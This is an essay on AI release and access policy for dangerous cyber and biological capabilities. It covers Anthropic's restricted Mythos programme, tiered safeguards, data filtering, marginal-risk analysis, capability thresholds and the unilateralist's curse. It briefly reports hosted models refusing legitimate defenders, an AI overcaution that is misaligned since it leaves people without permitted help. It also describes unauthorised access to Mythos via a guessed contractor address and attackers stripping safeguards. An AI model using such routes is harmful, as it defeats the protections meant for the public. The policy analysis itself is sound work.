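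Many people dismissed the announcement as a publicity stunt. Connor Leahy, a student, took it seriously but disagreed with it, and set out to copy the full model. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on cloud services, and Google lent him the computers for training through a scheme for researchers. He announced that he would publish his copy on 1 July, defended the plan in a long essay, and asked anyone who disagreed to change his mind. He still held his view after an hour's conversation with OpenAI's staff, but a later talk with Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed his mind. In a second essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy explained that he still stood by most of the first. But he thought that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's delays by then.

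Leahy gave up little, because his copy turned out to be weaker than even the small version OpenAI had already published. His restraint also didn't stop the two students at Brown University from publishing their own version that August. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That would be true whether the delay had worked or GPT-2 had never been dangerous. The nine-month delay produced much argument about publication but hardly any new defences, so it mainly set a precedent.

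### Keeping the model on the developer's computers

OpenAI offered its next flagship model, GPT-3, only as a hosted service. Toby Shevlane, who had written with Dafoe about when publishing research helps attackers, named and justified this arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022). He pointed out that an AI system is a tool as well as information. People had been treating it as information, which a developer either discloses or keeps secret, but a developer can let people use a tool without handing it over. Under structured access, the developer restricts what users may do with the system and stops them from altering or copying it to get around the restrictions. Hosting makes both much easier because users never have the model itself.

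The developer screens requests and answers with classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous content. If someone discovers a dangerous ability months after release, the developer can block its use for every customer at once.

Its weakness is that the provider sees requests but not the intentions behind them. The state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage posed as a security company, while Hugging Face's staff, who really were defending a network, met refusals. Suppose a thousand defenders and ten attackers ask a model, in much the same words, to find the flaws in a program and demonstrate that they are real. A classifier that uses only the wording can't refuse the attackers without also refusing the defenders, so the provider has to learn something about the people asking to tell them apart.

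### Favouring defenders

Differential access means deciding who gets a cyber capability to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Its proponents complained in 2025 that developers usually restrict a capability based on its harmful uses, without asking which defenders could use it safely. They described three approaches, which a developer can combine.

| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets them | Main drawback |
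|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk | Potentially everyone, with money or early access for defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt them | Attackers get them too, and nobody can recall open weights |
| Manage access | Medium-risk | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, under monitoring | Checking is slow and complicated, so fewer defenders benefit |
| Deny by default | Highest-risk, such as those that give a state's advantages in attack | A few thoroughly vetted defenders, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without |

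The developer chooses recipients by considering how much other people's security depends on a defender and how well that defender could use and protect a dangerous tool. "Keystone defenders", such as a major software supplier, rank high on both. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as a hospital with old equipment, matter to many people but lack skill. "Force multipliers", such as an independent researcher who reports flaws, are less critical themselves but make others more effective.

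Hospitals are the hard case because they badly need protection but could do little with a powerful hacking model and might fail to keep it secure. Under one proposed scheme, a government or another operator keeps a very capable system, gives hardly anyone access to it, and uses it to carry out realistic attacks on the networks of organisations that ask for them. A hospital learns where it is weak without receiving the model, and the operator can end the service at any time.

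That is an attractive way to separate a benefit from a danger, but the hospital still needs someone to repair the flaws the operator finds. The operator would also build up a list of weaknesses in the country's most important networks, which would be very valuable to a thief. If the operator were a government with its own hackers, it might be tempted to leave some of the flaws unfixed.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

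Anthropic came close to a deny-by-default policy in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic didn't plan to make it generally available, but gave access to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

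Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, which a vast range of software uses to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. It combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The software's maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

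In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that each would first have to meet the company's security requirements. A successful attack on the software of any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company selected organisations by how critical they are, much as the theory recommends. But it had admitted about 200 in total, and it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

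Giving defenders access first protects people only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute, so the number of organisations admitted matters less than what they repaired.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

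Anthropic was meanwhile scanning more than a thousand open-source projects itself, and progress there was much slower. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, including some that it passed on unchecked at their request, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Several maintainers could not take on more work, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

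Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing code that any business customer could buy, did better. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched it, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker and publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said the difference was largely because these companies were repairing their own code, while an open-source repair usually needs a volunteer who receives a report from a stranger. The comparison comes from the company that sells the tool, but it is awkward for a policy of withholding, because many of the flaws people fixed that month didn't require the restricted model.

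Later counts are larger and harder to interpret. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations, and that these organisations and Anthropic had produced over 9,300 patches. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

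The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has followed Anthropic's public ledger of findings in open-source software since it began. On 2 November the ledger contained 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. In the previous two months Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

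| What people counted | Flaws | Fixes | Fixes as a share of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Verified flaws from 33 organisations and Anthropic's own scanning, as published in October | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches | About 7% |
| All findings in Anthropic's open-source ledger, 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

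The last row looks so bad partly because the ledger includes many findings that nobody has checked yet. The 217 fixes would be about 4% of the 5,500 flaws that Anthropic had verified, which is still a poor rate. The ledger also misses repairs, including those that partners made to their own software, where the project probably did most of its good. Garrity himself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

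Garrity counts it against Anthropic that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws. This is weak evidence either way. Attackers should never get to use a flaw that a defender finds and repairs first, so a successful project would also produce a low number.

Garrity makes a better point about duplicates. Between September and November, the number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. He thinks this is because other people find and fix the same flaws while reports wait in the queue. If he is right, some flaws outside the 217 are already fixed, which is good for users. But it would also mean that people without Mythos are finding the same flaws, and some of those people will be attackers.

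In October Anthropic launched an opt-in scanner for open-source projects, which leaves maintainers to check the findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 reports, judged six to be minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Each false report takes an hour or two of volunteers' time, which the scheme is already short of. A developer that chooses the right recipients can still achieve little if it gives them more flaws than they can repair.

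### Exclusions and leaks

The first complaints came from European banks. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named when the project began, though Bank of America had also been testing Mythos from the start, according to The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026). More American banks soon gained access. In late April, Germany's central bank publicly urged the European Union to demand access too. It argued that without Mythos, Europe's banks couldn't realistically test themselves against an attacker who had it, The Next Web reported.

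European banks benefited indirectly, because the partners were repairing Linux, Windows and other software that the banks use. But banks also have a lot of their own code, and JPMorgan could examine its code with Mythos while a bank in Frankfurt could not. In May the partners still appeared to include no European institution, according to Payment Expert (2026). OpenAI, which was allowing hands-on use of its own model, saw an opportunity, and George Osborne, its head of relations with governments, wrote to the European Commission. A company that restricts access for safety thus gives its competitors a sales argument, which makes the restriction harder to maintain.

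A small group gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes how the group, which communicated through a private channel on the chat service Discord, got in through a contractor's systems by guessing the model's web address. One member worked for the contractor, and the group used what hackers had earlier learned about Anthropic's habits from another company. Fortune (2026) noted that the group was still using the model more than two weeks later, though reportedly not for attacks. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that the intrusion affected its core systems.

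The leak gave access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could end it once it found out. But a developer may not notice an unauthorised user who does nothing suspicious. Adding recipients also makes leaks more likely. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. A larger programme protects more people but is more likely to leak, whichever organisations the developer chooses.

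### One model with several sets of safeguards

In early June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Later that month it was selling one model to the public as Claude Fable, with safeguards that block dangerous cyber requests, and to selected users as Claude Mythos, with fewer safeguards. Either the safeguards had improved very quickly or the company had lowered its standard, and outsiders had little way to tell which.

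The arrangement solves much of the problem of exclusion, because the public gets a very capable model for law, medicine or programming and loses access only to the capabilities that Anthropic considers dangerous. But both versions contain those capabilities, so anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards has something close to Mythos, and anyone who steals the weights could remove the safeguards altogether.

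On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given security professionals looser safeguards on its less powerful models. Its customers now fall into four groups.

| Level of access | Who can have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, including Fable 5.1 | Anyone | Finding and repairing flaws in one's own code, with restrictions in place |
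| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Mythos 5.1 for defensive work, such as responding to intrusions and analysing malicious software |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised mock attacks and the building of tools for them |
| Specialized | A small group, including the existing Glasswing members | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, with almost no restrictions |

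The tiers match the checks to the danger, which a single list of partners can't do. A volunteer who maintains a popular program can now apply for Mythos without having to be trusted with everything a power company's testers need. The top tier is the least satisfactory. CNA reports that Anthropic vets each member of it together with the US government, so a European bank that wants to test an interbank system with the strongest tools needs consent from both. That may be sensible from an American point of view, but it increases the power of those who choose the recipients.

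The US government can also withdraw access. In June it briefly forced Anthropic to suspend both Mythos and Fable, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, and it later set up a voluntary process for examining the most powerful models before release. People usually count the power to revoke access as an advantage of hosting, but it may be a drawback for a hospital that depends on a hosted model for its defence, since an order aimed at the developer cuts off the hospital too.

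OpenAI divides its users in a similar way. It began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. The Free Press Journal reported that month, in "OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, claims lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in coding...", that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Selected users can get looser cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, which OpenAI planned to expand, according to its announcement, "GPT-6 Astra". AISI had the safeguards off when it found that Astra could take over a hardened network, so its result describes what a Daybreak user or someone who stole the model might achieve, rather than what an ordinary subscriber can.

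### Google's two-week restriction

Google began with a specialised model. In September it opened the Fairwind Program, which gave participants Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, a system that finds flaws and then writes and tests repairs. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) described the program as giving trusted defenders an "adaptation window" before attackers have the same abilities. Flynn, who heads security at Google, claimed that CodeMender could produce in minutes a repair that takes people weeks. If that is also true outside Google, it addresses the shortage that hampered Glasswing, at least for organisations repairing their own code.

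More than 650 partners were taking part at the launch, including governments, infrastructure operators and makers of widely used software. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out their obligations. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. A partner may give access only to its own security staff, must track what they do with it, and may not share or resell it. Partners do part of the policing because Google can check an organisation but can't easily judge every employee. Its check on a respectable bank, for example, would miss a dishonest employee.

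On 30 September Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and withheld it from the public. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that vetted defenders could use it without the usual guardrails. According to Arab News, early testers had already used it to find a flaw that other advanced models had missed, which exposed personal information in software used by hospitals around the world.

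The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was now available for everyone, naming developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Users of the free version still had no access, as Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* pointed out. Charging for access keeps out some spammers and careless people, but it hardly deters a ransomware gang, and it also excludes volunteers.

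Thirteen days was close to useless as a head start for defenders. Anthropic found that maintainers needed two weeks, on average, to fix one serious flaw, and the typical organisation in Verizon's study took 43 days to finish installing a patch. Google may have used the time mainly to test the model, which is a good reason to wait. The public version is designed to refuse requests that would help an attack, so the restriction that matters is the one Google kept on the version with specialised cyber capabilities. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that vetted defenders get that version, and that Google planned to admit hundreds more partners.

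By the end of 2026, all three companies had much the same arrangement. The temporary windows had become standing programmes in which the public uses a strong model with safeguards and approved defenders use it with fewer. This arrangement should last as long as the safeguards work and the weights stay secret. It does not help with a model whose weights the developer wants to publish, because people can remove refusals from their own copy and nobody can check who downloads it.

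### Leaving the knowledge out

A model learns most of what it knows from an enormous collection of text, and users can't unlock what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens if, before training, the developer removes the passages that would help someone make a biological weapon.

To filter the text, the researchers first used a program to search every document for terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. A small AI model then classified the flagged documents to determine which to remove, because a word search alone would discard a lot of harmless medical text. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full collection, to compare them.

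The filtered models did about as badly as guessing on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then trained the models further on the missing subject, as an attacker with a downloaded copy would. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words and fragments of words) of relevant text. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as the best alternative tested. This is a large improvement for open weights, because filtering is the only protection discussed here that remains in a downloaded copy.

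The researchers acknowledged that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for example through a connected search engine. They therefore regarded filtering as one layer of defence among several. They also thought filtering was better suited to removing knowledge than to preventing bad behaviour, because a model can be abusive without training on specialised material. Their models were small by the standards of 2025, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing material from the rest of biology. Their test questions measured knowledge related to making a weapon, but nobody tested whether a person could make one.

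Filtering also takes the knowledge away from the vaccine researchers who need it. A developer could train and host a second, unfiltered model for them. This would be expensive, but it might be worthwhile for biology because the researchers are few and easy to identify. The division would be firmer than the one between Fable and Mythos, since no trick could get the public model to reveal what it had never learned.

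The same method is much less promising for hacking. A filter can find dangerous passages about viruses because they are separate from most of biology. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its general skill at writing code and reasoning about it. A developer could remove every hacking manual and still have a model that can find flaws in a program and work out their consequences. To prevent that, the developer would have to make the model worse at programming, which most of its customers are paying for.

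## Criteria for deciding what to restrict

No single way of restricting access suits every capability, so somebody has to decide for each one. Turning the five premises of the button argument into questions people can answer helps with these decisions.

| Premise | Question | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One person could do great harm | How severe is the worst realistic harm, and can anyone reverse it? | Past attacks, simulations, recovery times |
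| 2. Someone will do it | How many people could do it only because of the release? | Trials with novices, records of misuse |
| 3. Defences won't stop it in time | How fast can defenders act? | Patching times, vaccine production |
| 4. Withholding keeps it from attackers | What substitutes exist? | Tests of rival and open models |
| 4. (continued) | Can the developer enforce the restriction? | Attempts to defeat safeguards, leaks |
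| 5. Withholding costs less than the harm | What beneficial use do people lose? | Refusals of legitimate work |
| 5. (continued) | What would end the restriction? | Conditions published in advance |

Premise 2 concerns people who could not carry out an attack without the model. If 50 of a model's users would attack someone and 40 of them could do so already, the release adds ten attackers, however many millions use it. It may also make the other 40 more dangerous, which affects severity. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a cyber capability can count as a systemic risk if it significantly lowers the barriers to entry or significantly increases the damage an attacker can do.

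The question of what would end a restriction tends to get the least attention. A company may profit from a restriction, so the restriction is likely to outlast its purpose unless the company has announced what would end it.

It matters whether the decision can be reversed, as well as whether the harm can. Suppose there is a 92% chance that a model is harmless and publishing its weights would benefit the public by 10 units, and an 8% chance that publishing them would cause a loss of 100. Publishing now is worth 1.2 units on average, so it is better than never publishing. But if six months of testing would reveal which case is true, and the delay would reduce the benefit by 2 units, waiting is worth about 7.4. Waiting loses this advantage if the tests wouldn't help distinguish the two cases. The advantage is also smaller for hosted access, which a provider can withdraw when something goes wrong,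 provided that the first failure isn't catastrophic.

### Risk compared with what people can already do

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do. The paper illustrates the method with the automated search for software flaws.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the harm, the people who might cause it and their resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
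2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had programs that search for flaws automatically, some of them free.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations protect their systems in layers, run the same search programs themselves and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. A company can monitor a closed model more easily, but it can't reliably tell a defender's search from an attacker's.
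5. **Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Language models had already helped a popular flaw-finding tool to test more code.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same six steps gave the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people. Open models let users make images of a particular person, many of the models could run on a phone, and the images had already harmed people. The method therefore doesn't justify every release, though some critics suspect it does.

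The verdict on software flaws is out of date, as steps 4 and 6 show. An open model has since turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, and many defenders install patches too slowly to keep up. Any finding of low marginal risk needs an expiry date, because it is based on the attackers and defenders of a particular year.

The deeper difficulty with step 4 is deciding what to do while the evidence is insufficient. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined had left the analysis incomplete. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to establish an added risk. But if a developer keeps publishing weights until somebody demonstrates misuse, the demonstration will come too late to withhold them. That rule is acceptable for a harm like spam but very bad for an engineered plague.

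The result also depends on what the model is compared with. A model may add a lot to what people can find with a search engine but nothing to what they can do with a rival's open model. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed release is safe, since people also get past the safeguards on hosted models. They didn't claim that their method for deciding on releases was complete. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and can't deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

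### Many small increments

Judging marginal risk one release at a time can miss a large increase in total risk, even if each measurement is perfect. Suppose developers release a model only if it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and each release adds 9%. Every release meets the limit, but after twenty of them the risk is 5.6 times what it was at the start.

If two laboratories are about to publish equivalent models in the same week, each can truthfully claim that its own release adds almost no danger because the other model is coming anyway, even though the two releases together add all of the danger.

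One way to stop each new release from raising the baseline for the next is to fix the baseline at a past date. OpenAI's formal threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for example, compares what a novice can do with the model to what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. But if free models already give dangerous help, a new model that adds nothing to it would still fail this comparison, and withholding it would protect nobody. Reviewers therefore need to measure both how much help the model adds to what is already available and how much the total has grown since 2021. The first measurement shows whether the decision about this model matters. The second shows how much defence people need and whether developers should have agreed on a common limit earlier.

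A rule about rivals raises the same problem. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may relax its requirements for handling dangerous capabilities if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Because OpenAI would judge each adjustment by the risk it adds, a series of small relaxations could pass the test of overall risk. The promise to stay more protective is a firmer limit, but it depends on how weak the least careful rival's safeguards are.

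### A review before release

Commey turns the comparison of attackers' and defenders' delays into a checklist. A laboratory would write a release memorandum containing:

- the period that the decision covers
- the groups of people it affects
- each group's chance of having the capability during that period, with and without the release
- the evidence for how much harm or protection each group would produce with it
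- the events that would reopen the decision

Commey suggests that any of four events should lead to a review before the next generation of models: a new foreign open model, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing the safeguards, or a failure to deliver promised protections. These are good criteria for deciding when to end a restriction, and the last two could also be reasons to tighten one.

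The laboratory can't supply all the evidence. It can test what happens when someone retrains the model for harmful purposes, but a cloud company knows more about how often legitimate requests are refused, and maintainers know how long it takes to produce a tested patch. Commey would have a regulator assess what substitutes exist worldwide and whether anyone could enforce a rule across borders. A head start for defenders would depend on milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than fixed dates.

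The checklist also covers emergencies such as Hugging Face's, when hosted models refused to help the defenders. Commey proposes that hospitals and other critical organisations prepare for them by keeping a vetted model on their own computers or by arranging an emergency mode with a provider. In that mode, the provider would identify the people responding, limit their permission to one case, keep records and review them afterwards.

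Most of a memorandum written today would be guesswork. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the number of attackers who could act only with an easy public release. Writing the guesses down still helps because other people can check them later. For example, if Anthropic had predicted that maintainers would quickly fix most of the serious flaws it reported, the slow pace of repairs would have been a reason to reconsider within weeks.

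### Capability thresholds

In practice, the leading companies begin with a simpler test, the capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose these areas because the risk in each was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The "net new" condition corresponds closely to marginal risk, and the last condition to the third premise of the button argument.

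| Threshold | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm |
| OpenAI's Critical | Open up unprecedented new routes to severe harm |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Significantly help attackers to make and use novel chemical or biological weapons, with damage that could far exceed past catastrophes such as Covid |

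OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, since a thief or a careless employee could cause the harm before release.

Anthropic's two thresholds are far apart. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't crossed CB-2. The distinction depends on the meaning of words such as "novel" and "significantly", which no test can settle by itself.

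On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to be placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

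Two days later OpenAI began to release it. Critical status requires stronger safeguards but doesn't forbid a release, so the label decides little about access. In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and gave the model, built to find and exploit flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching the Critical thresholds. Some revision is sensible, since the people who wrote the definitions in 2023 had to imagine such models. But a threshold is useful mainly because a company commits to it before it has a product to sell, and a company that changes the threshold when its models reach it loses much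 of that benefit.

Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two models that are equally good at finding software flaws would both cross the threshold, but the damage they could do may depend on when they are released. The first could do great damage if no open model comes close at the time, while the second could do very little if it is released a year later, when several open models come close and the software makers have finished their repairs.

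Thresholds, however, are less open to wishful thinking than Commey's fuller review, because testers can measure what a model does in a simulated network, whereas they have to estimate substitutes and defences. A company that wants to release its model can nearly always point to a rival that is about to catch up. It therefore seems best to base the decision to require a review on capability alone and to consider substitutes and defences during the review, so that a developer can't use a doubtful substitute to avoid it.

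In November 2026 OpenAI suggested that leading developers adopt shared thresholds. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing the next threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't lose business to careless ones. OpenAI proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The plan is mostly about keeping superintelligent systems under human control. It suits misuse less well, because a general score can't show whether a developer has filtered virology out of the training text.

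### The bird flu papers

In 2011, biologists tried to answer similar questions about research on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both teams wanted to publish their methods.

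In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research open to misuse, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials and scientists with a good reason to see the details would receive them separately. AI companies now use similar plans for selected access.

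The board reversed itself in March 2012, after reading revised versions of both papers. It supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. One reason was that it no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse. Fouchier's revision had made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board had also heard more about how countries watching for a pandemic could use the research to look for the dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Finally, the government had not found a practical way to share the details with only some people. The journals published both papers in full that spring and summer.

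Critics attacked both decisions. Many virologists had objected to the first as censorship that would keep the findings from health officials in the countries where the virus was circulating. After the second, board member Michael Osterholm complained in a letter that the organisers had designed the March meeting to produce that result and had included too few speakers who could explain the risks. Others thought the review came too late. Both viruses already existed, Fouchier had described his work at a conference months earlier, and the funders could have weighed the dangers before anyone did the experiments.

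The severity of the harm remained a matter of judgement, and several board members read the same papers as the majority but reached the opposite conclusion. Enforcement was the most practical obstacle, and it is where AI differs most from flu research. Customers of a hosted model never have the weights, so they can't copy them the way a recipient can photocopy a paper. A plan that failed for flu research could therefore work for a hosted model, but probably not for one whose weights are public.

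The dispute also shows that a restriction without a condition for ending it can last much longer than planned. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year.

### One developer's mistake

The board's split vote raises the question of who should decide when careful people disagree. If each developer decides alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups whose members all want what is best for the world but judge an action independently and make mistakes. If any member can act alone, the group acts too often, a problem Bostrom and his coauthors call the unilateralist's curse.

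Suppose that releasing a capability would do more harm than good, and that each of five well-meaning developers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that at least one releases it is then 67%. If they all reconsider a year later, and their new errors are independent of the old ones, the chance that at least one has released it rises to 89%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each kept the secret. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

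The 67% is probably too high for AI companies, whose errors aren't independent. They hire from the same small group of researchers, use many of the same tests and read one another's reports. If all five would make the same mistake, the chance of a wrongful release is 20%. Developers can also correct for the curse by becoming more cautious as their number grows, though they can hardly correct for rivals they don't know about. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' calculations, with a typical error of one unit, two developers should each release only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 units, and four developers only if they estimate it at more than one unit. For this reason, the LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues against treating the curse as a flaw that affects every group of agents, however well they reason.

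Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. Suppose each of the five also has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a good release dangerous.

| Rule | A harmful release goes ahead | The group blocks a good release |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can release | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority decides | 6% | 6% |
| Any one developer can block | 0.03% | 67% |

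If releasing a harmful capability and blocking a good one are equally common mistakes and do equal damage, majority rule is by far the best way to decide. If a harmful release does 100 times as much damage as blocking a good one, vetoes produce about an eighth of the loss that majority rule does. Vetoes therefore suit capabilities that could kill millions, but would be a terrible way to decide whether to release ordinary software.

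Rival companies can't easily vote on one another's products, and doing so would draw scrutiny from competition authorities. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out that almost any rule for choosing a single decider would lift the curse, even one that left the choice to the tallest person. They preferred to defer to existing institutions, such as laws and professional customs. One of their examples is a group of scientific journals that agreed, years before the bird flu dispute, to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice.

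History only weakly supports this advice. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded this when they considered how their principle would have worked in the past. Many valuable things began with someone who ignored the majority, which is a strong reason not to make conformity a general rule. But past dissenters rarely had the means to kill millions of people by being wrong.

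### Developers, auditors and governments

Developers know the most about their models and can act within hours, but they also have the most to gain from a wrong decision, whether to restrict or to release. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access keeps the revenue from a restriction while other people are left with weaker defences. A company that gives weights away to win users or undercut a competitor doesn't bear the harm from misuse. Internal committees are only a limited check on developers. At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

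In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most exposed. That is an argument for giving the public a say through somebody other than the developer, though the experts were judging who ought to act and did not assess who would decide well.

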